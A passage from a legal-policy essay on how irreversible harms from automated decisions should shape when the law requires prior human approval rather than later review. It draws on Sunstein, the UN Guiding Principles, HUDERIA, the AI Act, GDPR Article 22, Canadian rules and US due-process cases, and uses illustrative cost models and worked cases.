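By covering partial automation too, lawmakers can remove the incentive to add a person just to avoid the rules. A Canadian department can't escape the directive by adding an officer, because the directive already applies to software that assists one. The AI Act's two-person rule also applies regardless of how many people were already involved. In both cases, the required humans may still approve the output with little review, so the organisation needs to test their work. Such rules also cover many systems in which staff really do decide, and the organisations using those systems bear compliance costs too.

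## What makes a harm irreversible

The harm that remains after an official reverses a decision depends on what the person lost, how long the correction took and whether the person ever benefited from it.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose a city's software stops a man's housing benefit by mistake. He falls behind with the rent, his landlord evicts him, and he spends two months in a hostel. Then an official notices the error, pays him everything the city owes and finds him a similar flat in the same street. The man has suffered four kinds of loss:

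- The hostel did not take dogs, so he left his old dog at a shelter, which put it down. Nobody can restore this.
- He has a flat again, but he cannot get back the two months he spent in a dormitory. The correction restored his situation but not the lost time.
- A credit agency has his unpaid rent on file. It would delete the entry if he explained what had happened, but he does not know the entry exists. Restoration is possible but will probably never happen.
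- He sold his bicycle to buy food. He can buy a similar one with the money from the city, so money can substitute for what he lost.

These losses need different safeguards. A later review could have saved the dog only before the shelter put it down. Lost time builds up gradually, so a review that took two days instead of two months would have prevented most of it. A late payment is enough to make up for the bicycle, provided the man could manage without one until then.

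The credit entry is harder to classify. A single letter can fix it, so the harm could fairly be described as reversible and the man's ignorance treated as a separate problem. But a legislator who relies on that description will overestimate what later review achieves. In the earlier example, reviewers could have corrected all 1,000 wrongful refusals, but only 30 people got the right decision. Prior approval isn't necessarily the solution, since the city could report its own mistake to the credit agency without waiting for the man to ask.

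### Whether every event is irreversible

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) discusses the objection that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working can never get that afternoon back. If that counts as irreversible, a loan that arrives a week late is as irreversible as a dog's death, and a law requiring human approval for all irreversible effects would require it for every decision.

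Whether an event is irreversible depends partly on how people describe it. Sunstein points out that if a government builds a highway in May, nothing else will ever happen on that land in that month, but the government can remove the highway later. Similarly, it will always be true that the loan applicant had no money on 3 March, but the applicant's lack of a loan ends when the bank pays. Drafters can avoid this problem by asking what situation the person will be in after a correction, rather than whether the event can be erased from history.

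Few effects are either wholly reversible or wholly irreversible. Sunstein suggests placing them on a continuum according to how much they would cost to reverse. People can restore some lost forests at great expense, but nobody can bring back people killed by air pollution. Canada's questionnaire also treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

A permanent loss may also be too small to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, hardly justifies special precautions. Sunstein therefore considers the view that irreversibility only makes a harm worse, as a permanent injury is worse than a temporary one. If that were its only effect, legislators would not need a separate test for irreversibility, because a proper measure of the harm would already include its permanence.

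There are two reasons to think it is incomplete. One comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest and later learn that logging would have been better, they can still cut it down, but once they cut it down they can't reverse the decision. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, which economists call option value, and is worth some sacrifice when the authorities are uncertain and expect to learn more.

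Prior approval can have option value too. A city that keeps paying a benefit for two weeks while an official checks the case can still stop the payments afterwards, but it can't undo an eviction caused by stopping them too soon. The argument depends on the official learning something about the case in those two weeks, which won't happen if the file is left in a queue until somebody clicks "accept".

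A harm can also be irreversible because the loss differs in kind from a loss of money. People who mourn an extinct species do not think a payment could replace it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people accept some risk of losing them. A man might accept €500 from a court for the loss of his dog, but nobody would think the money gave him back what he lost. Sunstein adds that outsiders may never know whether an attempt to repair a loss is enough.

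Sunstein also warns that preventing one irreversible loss may cause another. Reducing fossil fuel use could increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has permanent risks. A city that keeps paying people while it checks their cases may never recover the money from those who were not entitled to it. Knowing that a harm is irreversible is therefore not enough to decide what to do about it.

Given this objection, "irreversible" is a poor yes-or-no test. The idea is still useful, because officials can estimate what share of a harm would remain after a correction. That share is close to zero for the late loan and 100% for the dog.

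### How existing law tests for it

Besides the EU regulators' "prolonged or permanent" factor and Canada's questionnaire, several other legal instruments ask whether somebody can repair a harm.

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are non-binding standards for states and companies, companies should judge the severity of an effect on human rights by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". An official United Nations guide defines scale as how grave the effect is and scope as how many people it affects. An effect is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Financial compensation counts as a remedy only to the extent that it helps return them to such a situation. By this definition, compensation from a city would remedy the loss of a bicycle but not the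 loss of a dog, however large the payment.

Under the principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should also begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. Suppose an appeals office receives two complaints on a Monday, one about €5,000 in back pay and the other about a €200 grant for travel to a funeral that Friday. The back pay will be worth the same next month. If the office sorted complaints only by amount, it would deal with the back pay first, and the person who needed the grant could miss the funeral.

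Another principle covers remedies that exist but that people rarely obtain. Under it, states should reduce barriers to the courts, such as high costs, a lack of lawyers willing to take a case, and rules against combining claims. These barriers matter for automated decisions because one faulty program can cause thousands of losses that are each too small to justify a lawsuit.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Severity again has three components, with "reversibility" in place of irremediability. Duration is part of scope, so assessors consider how long an effect lasts separately from whether anyone can repair it.

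HUDERIA treats reversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the effort that recovery would take. Assessors consider it separately for each affected group, because people's age and position in society influence how easily they recover. A tenant with savings might pay the rent for three months until the city corrects its mistake, while a tenant without savings loses the flat. HUDERIA lets organisations choose how to combine reversibility with the other factors, so two assessors could agree about every effect and still disagree about the overall risk.

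When the European Commission changes the list of high-risk uses, *Article 7* of the AI Act requires it to consider how easy outcomes are to correct or reverse. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy.

This qualification makes it difficult to use reversibility to distinguish between harms. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so any harm that could justify the addition counts as not easily reversible. A week's unlawful delay in paying a benefit and a permanent injury would be treated alike if both affected a fundamental right. The drafters may have had the reasonable aim of stopping companies from arguing that a violation is harmless because they can correct the database entry.

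Another criterion in Article 7(2) is whether EU law already provides effective redress other than claims for damages. A company therefore can't use the fact that injured people can sue for money to argue that its system is low-risk.

EU courts more readily accept money as a remedy when they decide whether to suspend a measure until the final judgment. An applicant must show a plausible case and an urgent need to avoid "serious and irreparable" harm. The test is similar to a severity threshold that requires prior human approval, because a judge must decide whether the measure may take effect before anyone has fully examined it.

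Judges treat seriousness and irreparability as separate questions. In *Electricite de France SA (EDF), v European Commission* (2013), the power company EDF had until October 2012 to either invest in a Belgian power plant project or sell it. EDF wanted to wait until the end of 2014, arguing that either choice would lose money in a weak market. A lower-court judge found the harm not serious enough, partly because EDF had not shown that the harm threatened its existence or market share. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice held that this was a mistake because those requirements concern whether a harm is irreparable, not whether it is serious, so a large loss can be serious even for a company that can afford it.

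EDF still lost because it had not shown that the market was likely to improve, and because losses on an €800 million investment could not endanger a group with annual turnover of more than €65 billion.

Financial harm is normally reparable under this case law, except when the loss could ruin the company before the final judgment, substantially reduce its market share, or be impossible to quantify and therefore to recover in full. The courts developed the ruin exception for businesses, but it fits the man in the hostel well. He lost his home before the money arrived, although a few months' rent would be a tiny sum to a power company. Whether a payment comes too late to repair a loss can therefore depend on the finances of whoever suffered it.

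Judges may have to intervene before non-financial harm occurs. In July 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union provisionally ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest, where a later judgment could not have restored the felled trees. The order also covered the removal of centuries-old dead spruces, and it allowed an exception where public safety was at risk.

A strict test of irreparability can leave people without protection, as the Court of Justice's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 23 April 2015* acknowledges. Vanbreda, an insurance broker, had lost a contract with the European Commission to a competitor. Its loss was serious but not irreparable, because money could compensate for it. The Vice-President accepted that if judges always applied this reasoning, companies that lose a public contract could almost never get the award suspended, which would conflict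 with their right to effective legal protection.

EU procurement law addresses this problem by making a public authority wait at least 10 days between choosing a winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can ask a court to intervene. Once the contract is signed, national law may limit them to damages. Lawmakers could require the same wait for automated decisions. If the city had been required to warn people 10 days before stopping a benefit, the man could have objected while he still had his flat, and officials would have had to check only the contested cases. The wait would not help people who ignored the warning or did not understand it.

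| Test | Question | Does money count? | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Can people return to an equivalent situation? | Only as far as it restores that situation | Which harms a company should address first |
| HUDERIA | How much effort would recovery take for each group? | The definition does not mention it | How far the organisation should assess and reduce the risk |
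| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Can people easily correct or reverse the outcome? | Claims for damages do not count as redress | Whether the Commission changes the list of high-risk uses |
| EU interim relief | Would the applicant suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment? | Yes, it normally makes a loss reparable | Whether a judge suspends the measure |

The tests differ most in how they treat money. The UN definition seems the most useful for automated decisions. Under it, compensation can repair a harm, but only if the money would restore the person's situation, so officials have to look at what the person lost.

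### When a hearing must come first

American constitutional law has addressed timing more directly. The government may not take a person's property without due process of law, and in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided whether officials must hold a hearing before they stop a benefit or may hold it afterwards. Neither of the leading cases involved software.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare recipients in New York City. They could object in writing before the city stopped their payments and have a full hearing afterwards. Those who won the hearing received the money the city had withheld. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because welfare recipients have little or nothing else to live on, and someone entitled to the payments could become desperate while waiting. The city therefore had to let recipients appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses before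 it stopped the money. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying money it did not owe.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments after concluding, largely from medical reports, that his disability had ended. The Court held that a full hearing afterwards was sufficient, and based its decision on three factors:

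- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected recipients to be better able to manage during the wait, on welfare if necessary. Medical reports were also easier to assess in writing than disputes about a witness's honesty, and anyone who won the later hearing would receive full back pay.

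The two rulings are consistent in principle, since neither depended on the size of the monthly payment. A disability benefit could be larger than a welfare payment, yet the welfare recipient was entitled to an earlier hearing because going without the money could do damage that back pay would not repair. In terms of the model below, the Court thought a later correction would repair most of the harm in *Mathews* but not in *Goldberg*.

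In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court judged the potential harm by the type of benefit. Recipients of disability benefits often waited more than a year for a decision after their payments stopped. According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, the Eldridge family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay could replace the missing benefits but could not undo that hardship. The majority answered that procedures have to suit typical cases rather than exceptions. That is a fair point about cost, but it is less convincing when officials could identify many of the exceptions by asking people whether they had other income.

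The judges in *Mathews* also had trouble measuring the risk of error. Of the decisions that people appealed to a hearing, 58.6 per cent were overturned, but these reversals were only 3.3 per cent of all terminations. The true error rate could lie between these figures or outside them, because nobody had checked the cases of people who did not appeal.

### A simple model of prior approval and later review

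The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the repairable share of a harm can determine when a human should act.

As before, *p* is the software's error rate, *H* the harm from an uncorrected error and *q* the share of errors that a human catches beforehand. Let *d* be the share that later review catches, and *r* the share of the harm that a later correction repairs. (In the earlier formula for reviewers' own mistakes, *r* had a different meaning.)

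Prior approval prevents an average harm of *p* × *q* × *H* per decision, and later review repairs *p* × *d* × *r* × *H*. Prior approval is therefore the better choice when

*pH*(*q* − *dr*) > its extra cost.

The extra cost is the additional staff time, plus any harm that people suffer while they wait for approval.

Suppose the software makes errors in 2 per cent of cases and an uncorrected error does €1,000 of harm. Prior approval catches half of the errors, and later review catches 40 per cent. If a correction repairs 90 per cent of the harm, prior approval prevents 20 × (0.5 − 0.36) = €2.80 more harm per decision than later review. If a correction repairs nothing, the difference is 20 × 0.5 = €10. If prior approval costs €5 more per decision, the office should rely on later review in the first case and on prior approval in the second, although an uncorrected error does the same harm in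 both. The two options are equally good when a correction repairs 62.5 per cent of the harm.

The kinds of loss described earlier affect different parts of the formula. The death of the dog and the lost months reduce *r*, while a substitute such as a new bicycle increases it. The unnoticed credit entry reduces *d*, because nobody asks for a correction. This can matter as much as *r* does:

| Situation | *d* | *r* | Gain from prior approval | Worth an extra €5? |
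|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable harm, some errors caught later | 0.4 | 0.9 | €2.80 | No |
| Irreparable harm, some errors caught later | 0.4 | 0 | €10.00 | Yes |
| Repairable harm, almost no errors caught later | 0.03 | 0.9 | €9.46 | Yes |
| Repairable harm, most errors caught later | 0.8 | 0.9 | −€4.40 | No |

In the third row, *d* is 0.03, as in the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful refusals. Prior approval is then nearly as justified for a harm that a correction would almost completely repair as for one that nobody can repair. But the office could instead make later review easier to obtain. In the last row, later review prevents more harm than prior approval even before the office considers the cost.

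Whether prior approval is worth the money also depends on the size of the harm. If it costs an extra €5 and later review catches 40 per cent of errors, prior approval is worthwhile for irreparable harms above €500 and for harms that are 90 per cent repairable above about €1,790. It may therefore be justified for a very large harm that is mostly repairable but not for a small irreparable one.

In the model, the two safeguards are alternatives, but an office can use both. If people can still appeal after a human has approved the decision, and appeals catch 40 per cent of the remaining errors, adding prior approval gains €6.40 instead of €2.80 when corrections repair 90 per cent of the harm. That exceeds the €5 extra cost, so the office should add prior approval in both cases. At a higher extra cost, such as €8, the better choice would again differ between the two cases.

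Some people may also need prior approval even when the average gain is too small to justify it for everybody. Suppose a correction repairs all of the harm for nine people in ten and none of it for the tenth. The average repair is again 90 per cent and the average gain is €2.80, so prior approval for everybody is not worth €5. But the gain is €2 for each of the nine and €10 for the tenth. An office that could tell them apart would send only the tenth person's case to an official for prior approval. To identify such people, a housing benefit office could start by asking claimants whether they could still pay next month's rent if the payments stopped.

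## Do significance tests capture irreversibility?

A law that requires human involvement for significant effects will cover many irreversible harms, such as losing a home or a night's liberty, because those harms are also significant. It may still miss others, or require a human only after the damage is done. This concern is based on an analysis of the rules, not on the position of a court or regulator.

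1. Significance tests mainly measure how large an effect is.
2. The size of an effect and its reversibility can vary separately.
3. Later review repairs only the reversible part of a harm.
4. Therefore, a threshold based on size can leave some irreversible harms without prior approval.

The conclusion is just that such gaps can exist, and it holds only if no other rule requires a human check in those cases. A harm can go unchecked because it is too small to meet the threshold, or because it meets the threshold but an exception lets the organisation rely on later review. The argument covers only harms that are too small, but the exceptions may leave more damage unchecked.

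### Whether permanence already counts

Defenders of the existing tests can argue that permanence already counts towards significance. The EU regulators' guidelines list a "prolonged or permanent" impact as one of three alternative criteria. If the guidelines are read literally, a permanent effect would qualify even if it changed little else in the person's life. Canada's questionnaire also includes a question on reversibility.

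This answer shows that significance tests measure more than size. However, "prolonged or permanent" describes only duration, and a short effect, such as a night in a cell, can also be irreversible.

The ICO's draft guidance for Britain keeps versions of two of the EU criteria but drops the third, prolonged or permanent impact. The guidance also lists nine areas of life that organisations can check if they are unsure whether an effect is significant. These include finances, health, housing and reputation, but not permanence or reversibility.

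The Canadian questionnaire has many more questions about the size of an effect than about whether it can be reversed. In the impact section of the 2025 version, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, five questions concern how strongly the decision could affect rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. A sixth covers the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. One question covers reversibility and one covers duration.

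A published assessment shows how few points reversibility and duration can add. On an older version of the questionnaire, a Canadian government system for reducing an Employment Insurance backlog received one point for having "reversible" impacts and one because they were likely to be brief. It received three points for replacing a human decision. If each worse answer on reversibility adds one more point, "irreversible" adds only three points more than "reversible", which is less than 2 per cent of the current maximum of 169.

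It is therefore fair to claim that significance tests mainly measure size, provided the word "mainly" stays in.

### Whether grave harms are irreversible anyway

A legislator who measures only the size of a harm might still catch most irreversible harms if size and irreversibility usually go together. According to the official United Nations guide to severe human rights impacts, the larger an impact's scale or scope, the harder it often is to remedy.

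But a threshold can miss many irreversible harms if small harms are much more common than large ones. Suppose software makes 10,000 mistakes. Of these, 1,000 cause large harms, 900 of them irreversible, and the other 9,000 cause smaller harms, 900 of them irreversible. A large harm is nine times as likely to be irreversible as a small one, yet half of the irreversible harms are small and fall below the threshold.

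Defenders of a size threshold can fairly reply that it could still cover most of the irreversible harm by value. If the large harms average €20,000 and the small ones €500, the irreversible harms above the threshold total €18 million and those below it €450,000, so the threshold covers about 98 per cent of the value.

However, a law can cover a decision without requiring a human to check it first. If organisations may rely on later review for half of the decisions above the threshold, €9 million of irreversible harm, 20 times what the threshold misses, will happen before a human reviews those decisions. The figures are invented, and some of these losses may have no sensible price. But if irreversible harms above the threshold are much larger than those below it, lawmakers have more to gain from requiring earlier checks above the threshold than from lowering it.

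### Whether anyone can tell in advance

The claim that later review repairs only reversible harm is close to true by definition. Later review can still protect other people, because an official who finds one wrongful refusal may correct the software before it causes another. Penalties can also make companies more careful. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine for Uber with automated decisions under Article 22. But neither a software fix nor a fine paid to the state compensates the first victim.

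A more practical objection is that nobody can reliably predict which harms will be irreversible. Stopping a benefit leads to an eviction only if the tenant has no savings, the landlord won't wait and the city is slow to correct its mistake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that the risks of automated decision-making are hard to anticipate fully during development. It recommends reviewing the assessment regularly throughout the system's life, but this cannot help people who suffered a permanent loss before the first review.

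The same uncertainty affects judgments about the size of an effect. The ICO accepts that similar decisions may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. In its draft, it tells organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can accurately separate the two groups. Lawmakers could take the same approach to irreversibility. A storage company cannot know which folder contains the only picture of a dead relative, so it would have to treat every permanent deletion of personal photographs as irreversible.

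Classifying types of decision is also easier than predicting what will happen to each person. Deletion, detention and missing a fixed date are hard to undo for almost everybody. For other decisions, an organisation can look for groups that are less able to recover. The Government of Canada draft already requires departments to do a similar analysis at Level II and above, examining how automation might affect different parts of the population. A department could use that analysis to find out whether claimants without savings would lose their homes.

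An organisation doesn't need to be certain that a harm is irreparable before requiring prior approval, because the two mistakes have different costs. In the earlier model, an uncorrected error did €1,000 of harm and prior approval cost €5 more per decision than later review. Using prior approval for a harm that is 90 per cent repairable wastes €2.20 per decision, while relying on later review for an irreparable harm loses €5. With these figures, prior approval is worthwhile once the chance that the harm is irreparable exceeds about 31 per cent.

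The objection is therefore a reason to use broad categories and cautious defaults. It doesn't show that reversibility is too uncertain to use.

### Six cases under the three instruments

Six cases show how the instruments treat losses that differ in size and reversibility. We assume that each instrument is in force and binds the organisation, even if that is not true in reality, and that no human has yet played a meaningful part in the decision. No court or regulator has classified these particular cases, so the results are interpretations.

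Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies only to remote biometric identification, which occurs in one of the six cases. Duties under the Canadian directive apply in every case "as determined by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment". Irreversible effects alone cannot raise a system to Level III, so the Canadian results rest on guesses about the other answers in the system's assessment.

In the first case, the bank customer gets the loan a week late because an automated decision initially refused it. The refusal clearly meets the Article 22 threshold, so whether a human must act first depends on whether the automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. If it is, the bank can wait for the customer to ask for a review. That is enough here because correcting the refusal repairs almost all the harm.

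In the second case, a city stops a tenant's housing benefit by mistake and repays it after the tenant has been evicted. Stopping the benefit has a "legal effect". The contract exception does not apply, because the tenant receives the money under a statute, and it is doubtful that a tenant who depends on the city can freely consent. A human must therefore decide before the benefit is stopped, unless a law authorises the automated decision and provides other safeguards. The same would be true if the tenant had €50,000 in the bank and faced no eviction. A Canadian department might honestly rate the effects of such a system as reversible, because repayment settles the matter for most claimants.

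In the third case, police detain a man for two days after a false face match. Detention has a legal effect, and he has neither signed a contract nor agreed to the search, so Article 22 requires a person to assess the match before the arrest unless a law authorises the automated decision. An officer who only carries out the arrest has not assessed the match. The AI Act requires two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" it, unless lawmakers have used the exception for policing.

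The fourth case is a student who loses a university place because of a wrong automated grade and has to wait a year for another. Something similar happened in England in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. On 13 August, students received grades from a statistical model that had lowered almost 40 per cent of those their teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model's grades four days later, but by then some courses were full and some students had to defer for a year. The exam regulator, Ofqual, maintained that the grades did not involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Whether a decision is "solely" automated can therefore matter as much as whether it "significantly" affects someone. If the decision was solely automated, it almost certainly meets the threshold, since the regulators' guidelines mention university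 admissions and the ICO's draft mentions awarding grades. If the organisation can rely on a contract or consent, the student gets only a later review, perhaps after term has begun.

In the fifth case, a storage company's software wrongly deletes a customer's photographs. The customer can argue that this is a "permanent" impact under the EU guidelines, but the company might reply that losing holiday pictures is not comparable to losing a legal right. The company would probably also rely on its contract and argue that it has too many accounts for staff to check. If it succeeds, the customer gets only a review after the deletion.

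The sixth case involves many small price rises. An online supermarket's software finds that a customer rarely compares prices and charges them 20 cents extra on each of the 50 items they buy every week. The customer loses €10 a week, or €520 a year. The EU regulators were concerned about prices high enough to keep people from using a service, and an extra 20 cents is not enough to do that to anyone. But the ICO's draft says dynamic pricing may significantly affect people's choices, and the Amsterdam appeal court's approach to ride allocation would support looking at the yearly total. The result depends on whether the court applies "similarly significantly affects" to one price or to all of them.

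| Case | Can a correction repair the harm? | GDPR, Article 22 | Canada's directive | AI Act, Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused, then granted | Almost entirely | Human required, usually after the effect | Uncertain; extensive financial data would raise the score | No human required |
| Benefit repaid after an eviction | The money, but not the lost home | Human required before the effect, unless a law authorises automation | Prior human decision unlikely if the program is simple | No human required |
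| Two days' detention on a false match | No | Human required before the effect, unless a law authorises automation | Prior human decision more likely; analysing images raises the score | Two people required before the effect, unless a law lifts the rule |
| University place lost for a year | The place, but not the year | Human required, before or after depending on the exception | Uncertain | No human required |
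| Photographs permanently deleted | The account, but not the pictures | Human probably required, usually after the effect | Uncertain; analysing images raises the score | No human required |
| Many small price rises | Almost entirely, if the customer notices | Uncertain, and probably after the effect if required | Uncertain; extensive customer data would raise the score | No human required |

Article 22 probably gives the loan applicant and the owner of the photographs the same right to a later review, although that review would repair nearly all of the applicant's harm and almost none of the owner's. The tenant gets an earlier check because the tenant has no contract with the city. A private insurer that stopped a disability pension might be able to rely on its contract and offer only a later review, even though the policyholder could also be evicted.

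The detained man has the best protection because a camera identified him, which brings his case under Article 14(5) of the AI Act. This protection does not depend on whether the harm is irreversible. If the police had detained him because software confused two people with the same name, Article 14(5) would not apply, even though he would have lost the same two days.

Canada's directive could require human approval for a minor decision but not for a severe one. A pricing system that collected enough personal data could reach Level III, so an official would have to approve every 20-cent increase, while a simpler program could stop somebody's rent money without an official's approval.

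### More weight for irreversibility in a score

Three rule changes could reduce these gaps. They are options for comparison, based partly on existing rules in other areas of law, and the figures are illustrative.

In a scoring system such as Canada's, officials could give irreversible effects more points without writing a new legal test. They could still take the automated system's other risks into account.

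The change would mainly affect systems just below the boundary. Suppose "irreversible" is now worth 4 points out of 169 and the Secretariat raises it to 20, making the maximum 185. A system with irreversible effects and 75 points from other questions would rise from 47 to 51 per cent, which would move it from Level II to Level III and require a human to make the final decision. A system with only 50 points from other questions would rise from 32 to 38 per cent and stay at Level II. The 15 per cent deduction for good mitigation could also return the first system to Level II.

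A higher maximum also lowers the percentage score of every system whose points stay the same, and levels depend on that percentage. A system with reversible effects and 87 points would fall from 51 to 47 per cent, and officials would no longer have to make the final decision. The Secretariat could prevent this by lowering the boundaries between the levels or by continuing to divide by 169.

An answer of "irreversible" would guarantee a human decision by itself only if it were worth about 170 points, slightly more than all the other questions together. A separate rule requiring a human decision for irreversible effects would do the same thing more simply.

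This change would not help under Article 22 or Article 14(5), because neither uses a score. The closest existing model is the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, but an organisation that wants to avoid human review can give reversibility a low weight.

### Irreversibility as a sufficient trigger

Lawmakers could instead require a human to approve a decision in advance whenever it is likely to cause irreversible harm, whatever its score or legal basis. The UN guide on human rights impacts supports part of this idea, because it says an impact can be severe solely because it cannot be remedied, but it does not require a human to approve individual decisions.

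This kind of trigger would cover the detention, the deleted photographs and the university place, because the lasting loss is obvious from the type of decision. It might miss the eviction unless the rule referred to the tenant's situation after a correction, because the city could claim that stopping a benefit is reversible.

The trigger would also need a minimum level of harm to exclude trivial losses. The rule could cover harms that are "irreversible and more than minor", which would again require a judgment about size, but with a much lower threshold than "similarly significant".

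The number of reviewers the rule requires depends on how broadly organisations interpret it. Suppose a benefits office makes a million decisions a year and each review takes ten minutes. If 3 per cent of the decisions risk irreversible harm, reviewing them takes about 5,000 hours, or three full-time employees. If cautious lawyers put 40 per cent in that category, the office needs about forty employees, and they may soon start approving files without reading them.

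EU law already requires a human to make some decisions. Under the 2024 directive on platform work, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally detrimental decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement this. A driver whom an app suspects of fraud should therefore get a human decision before losing the account, with no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. The "equally detrimental" test is again about the size of the effect, not whether it can be reversed. Still, lawmakers can require prior human approval for a named group of decisions without requiring it for all significant ones, as they did in this directive.

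### A delay before the decision takes effect

Organisations could also let software decide but warn the affected person and wait before acting on its decision, much as EU authorities must wait before signing a public contract. If the person objected in time, a reviewer could still prevent all of the harm.

This has worked for decades in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States must normally give people at least 10 days' notice before ending or reducing their coverage. If somebody requests a hearing before the change takes effect, coverage generally continues until the decision. If the state wins, it may try to recover the cost. The rules follow the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* and apply whether or not software was involved.

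A delay does not help people who don't respond to the warning. It also cannot help with most detentions, because a suspect given ten days' warning would leave. It would do little about small price rises, since few customers would object to an extra 20 cents.

The cost of waiting varies widely. Suppose a city stops 1,000 benefits a month, each worth €30 a day, and 950 of these decisions are correct. A ten-day delay would mean paying €285,000 to people who are not entitled to it, and the city may never recover much of that. Having an official check all 1,000 files at €10 each would cost €10,000. Even if the official missed half of the mistakes, the city might reasonably prefer this to a delay. The storage company, by contrast, can keep an ordinary photo collection for another month at very little cost. It can block access to the account in the meantime so that any illegal material cannot spread.

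The three options would have these effects in the four cases where a correction comes too late:

| Case | More weight in the score | Irreversibility as a trigger | Ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit repaid after an eviction | Helps only if the department predicts evictions and the system is near the boundary | Helps if the rule covers consequences for the tenant's home | Helps if the tenant objects in time |
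| Two days' detention | Helps only if the system is near the boundary | Helps if the reviewer notices the false match | Does not help |
| University place lost for a year | Helps only if the system is near the boundary | Helps if the reviewer notices the wrong grade | Helps if the university holds the place |
| Photographs permanently deleted | Helps only if the system is near the boundary | Helps if the reviewer understands the picture's context | Helps if the customer sees the warning |

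Lawmakers could combine a delay with a trigger for prior approval, because each works in different situations. A delay works when waiting does little harm, as with the photographs. Prior approval is better when waiting is expensive or would defeat the purpose, as with benefits and arrests. Loan refusals could continue to take effect immediately if the bank offered a quick review, except where the applicant had a deadline for buying a home.

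Safety mechanisms that have to act immediately cannot include a delay or a human check, so people's protection depends on how well the organisation tested the software beforehand.
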